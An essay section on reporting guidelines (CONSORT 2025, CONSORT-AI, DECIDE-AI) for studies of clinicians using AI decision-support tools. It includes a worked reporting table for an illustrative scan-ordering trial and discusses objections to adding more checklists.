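| Topic | What to state in the scan trial | Guideline item, or reason to state it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| User recruitment | The investigators invited 110 physicians in four departments; 80 agreed, and each arm had 40, with a median of nine years' experience | CONSORT 2025 12b; DECIDE-AI 3b, 9b; NPT for the physicians in each arm |
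| Training | Physicians with the tool had a ten-minute demonstration and five practice cases | CONSORT-AI 5 (vi); DECIDE-AI 3c |
| Output display | A box beside the record displays "scan" or "don't scan", with no probability; the paper includes a screenshot | CONSORT-AI 5 (v); DECIDE-AI 4c |
| Final decision | The physician records a first decision, opens the advice and then decides; a consultant approves a trainee's order | CONSORT-AI 5 (vi); DECIDE-AI 5b |
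| Three performances | Physicians made the right decision for 680 of 1,000 patients without the tool and 750 of 1,000 with it (difference 7 points, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.8, allowing for clustering). For the 910 patients with enough data for advice, the tool alone was right for 614 and physicians with it for 683 | Physicians with and without the tool: CONSORT 2025 26. Tool alone: no item; readers need it to see what physicians added to the advice |
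| Workload | Mean raw NASA-TLX score after the last shift (0 to 100, higher is worse): 45 with the tool (30 of 40 answered), 50 without (40 of 40). Physicians spent 6.7 hours reading advice | No item names workload, though CONSORT 2025 14 covers the definition of any outcome; fewer scans may mean more work for physicians |
| Trust | Mean score on the 12-question Trust in Automation Scale, about the scan tool, after the last shift: 4.4 out of 7 (30 of 40 answered) | No item; low trust may explain why some physicians never opened the advice |
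| Reliance | The tool and the first decision differed in 150 visits. Physicians switched in 80 of the 110 where the tool was right and in 10 of the 40 where it was wrong | Agreement: DECIDE-AI 12. Right and wrong advice separately: no item; following wrong advice can harm patients |
| Log flow | Of 1,000 eligible visits, the screen displayed advice in 820, physicians opened it in 600, and the log has a first decision for 500; the software failed to save 30 first decisions | Use: CONSORT 2025 24a; DECIDE-AI 10a. Missing events: no item; they change the denominators |
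| Errors | Two physicians reviewed every record after 30 days. The tool missed 9 of 91 patients who needed a scan and advised 287 unnecessary scans; physicians scanned five of the nine it missed | The tool's errors: CONSORT-AI 19; DECIDE-AI 13a. What physicians did about them: no item; it determines whether an error reaches the patient |
| Version changes | All sites used version 2.1; on day 40 the hospital fixed a display fault, and the paper gives scan rates before and after | CONSORT-AI 5 (i); DECIDE-AI 11 |

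The row on three performances can be hard to fill in because it assumes that a panel can settle which decision was right, and for many treatments there is no single correct answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a way around this. Clinicians each judged four written cases, three with AI advice and one without, and their decisions were scored for quality. To estimate how someone who always followed the AI would have scored, the researchers used the scores of unaided decisions that happened to agree with its advice. They used this estimate to classify the advice in each case as good or poor, then measured how closely clinicians followed each kind.

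The method puts all three performances on one scale without a reference standard for each case. But clinicians who reached the AI's decision unaided may also have handled the rest of the case better, so the simulated score may overstate the AI's performance. The researchers label the comparison exploratory.

Authors reporting log flow have to define "use". In the experiment in *First, do NOHARM*, an answer counted as AI-assisted if the physician had sent the assistant at least one message or reported using an AI resource. The second condition covers outside chatbots, whose use would not appear in the study's own log. The trial in *From Tool to Teammate* collected full transcripts from every participant, which showed that six of the 70 physicians had not followed the instructions in every case. Some, for example, pasted in the case but not their own answers. All six were in the group that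 saw the AI's opinion second, and they were kept in the analysis. Without the transcripts, readers might have assumed that the AI had commented on those physicians' reasoning.

The row on errors should cover the physicians' mistakes as well as the tool's. In the safety review of AI Consult's first version, Agweyu and colleagues found 67 harmful recommendations that ended up in the final notes, and 118 visits in which a risk in the clinician's original notes was gone from the final version. Reporting only one of these numbers would make the tool look either dangerous or harmless.

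### Objections to more checklists

The strongest objection to combining guidelines is that authors fill in long checklists mechanically. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), which tests how language models respond to patients' preferences in written cases, includes a table labelled as the DECIDE-AI checklist, but its 17 items are not the ones in DECIDE-AI. The table's second item is a "structured summary of trial design, methods, results, conclusions", which is almost word for word an item from CONSORT 2010. DECIDE-AI's second item covers intended use and intended users. The table's seventh item is the setting of data collection, while DECIDE-AI's is human factors. A reviewer who saw only a full column of page references might conclude that the paper had dealt with the users.

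*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* is another study of written cases. Six senior clinicians rated 288 answers, half from a chatbot and half from clinicians. The paper explains why the researchers chose DECIDE-AI and what they used it for, such as describing the intended users, human oversight and possible failures. Readers can therefore see that the guideline is a loose fit, since it covers live use and nobody treated a patient with the chatbot's help.

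Citing a checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting. In the audit by Ko and colleagues, the technical gaps persisted in reports that cited CONSORT-AI, and only 17 of all 74 reports fully described the algorithm version. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found that six studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items in DECIDE-AI, and only one of the six described the users.

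It is better to add few items and make each entry easy to check. Under the instructions on the CONSORT form that the EQUATOR Network distributes, authors give exact locations, such as "Results; paragraph 2", and explain any item they leave out. For a human-AI team study, an editor could spot-check the entries for users, reliance and errors in a few minutes. A reliance entry that points to a paragraph about model accuracy suggests that the authors filled in the form without reading it.

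The second objection is that there are too many guidelines already. López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, found 46 frameworks by February 2026. Evans and colleagues had found 32 by September 2024, but they used different inclusion criteria, so the difference between the counts doesn't measure growth. Some authors respond by citing several guidelines at once. *Machine Learning for Estimating Cardiorespiratory Fitness in Patients With Obesity*, a protocol for building a prediction model and following a cohort of patients, names four, three of which are for trials, although the study isn't a trial. TRIPOD+AI and STROBE would have been enough.

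The number of guidelines burdens authors, but the guidelines overlap little on the clinician's role. Human oversight was the least covered of the ethical principles that López Medina and colleagues looked for, at 24.4%. They want standardised frameworks, and Ko and colleagues want an extension for generative AI. Either would add to the number of guidelines unless it replaced an existing one. CONSORT 2025 is a better precedent because its developers moved items from several extensions into the main checklist. A revised CONSORT-AI could incorporate DECIDE-AI's items on users, so that trial authors would need one AI checklist instead of two.

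The third objection is lack of space. *Outcome reporting recommendations for clinical trial protocols and reports* warns that authors who described every recommended detail about their outcomes would struggle to fit them into expensive journal "real estate". But many items take only a sentence. *Bridging the experience gap*, a simulation study of junior anaesthetists, covers the model, input, output, interaction, errors, users and workflow in about 100 words. It names DeepSeek-R1, used through the public website, but omits the release date, which would have added only a few words. The date matters because the study ran for about six months and a website's model can change.

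The rest can go in supplements. The EQUATOR Network's instructions allow this, but advise authors to give priority to the items that matter most to their readers. In the Kenyan trial, however, the officers' characteristics are in a supplementary table, and the main text reports only that they were similar in the two arms. The investigators randomised the officers, so the officers' experience belongs in the main text. In the scan trial, the main text would need the physicians' characteristics, the three performances, the switches to right and wrong advice, and the log's flow diagram. The screenshot, the training slides, the wording of the questionnaires and the event definitions could go in the supplement, with a reference to each where the reader needs it.
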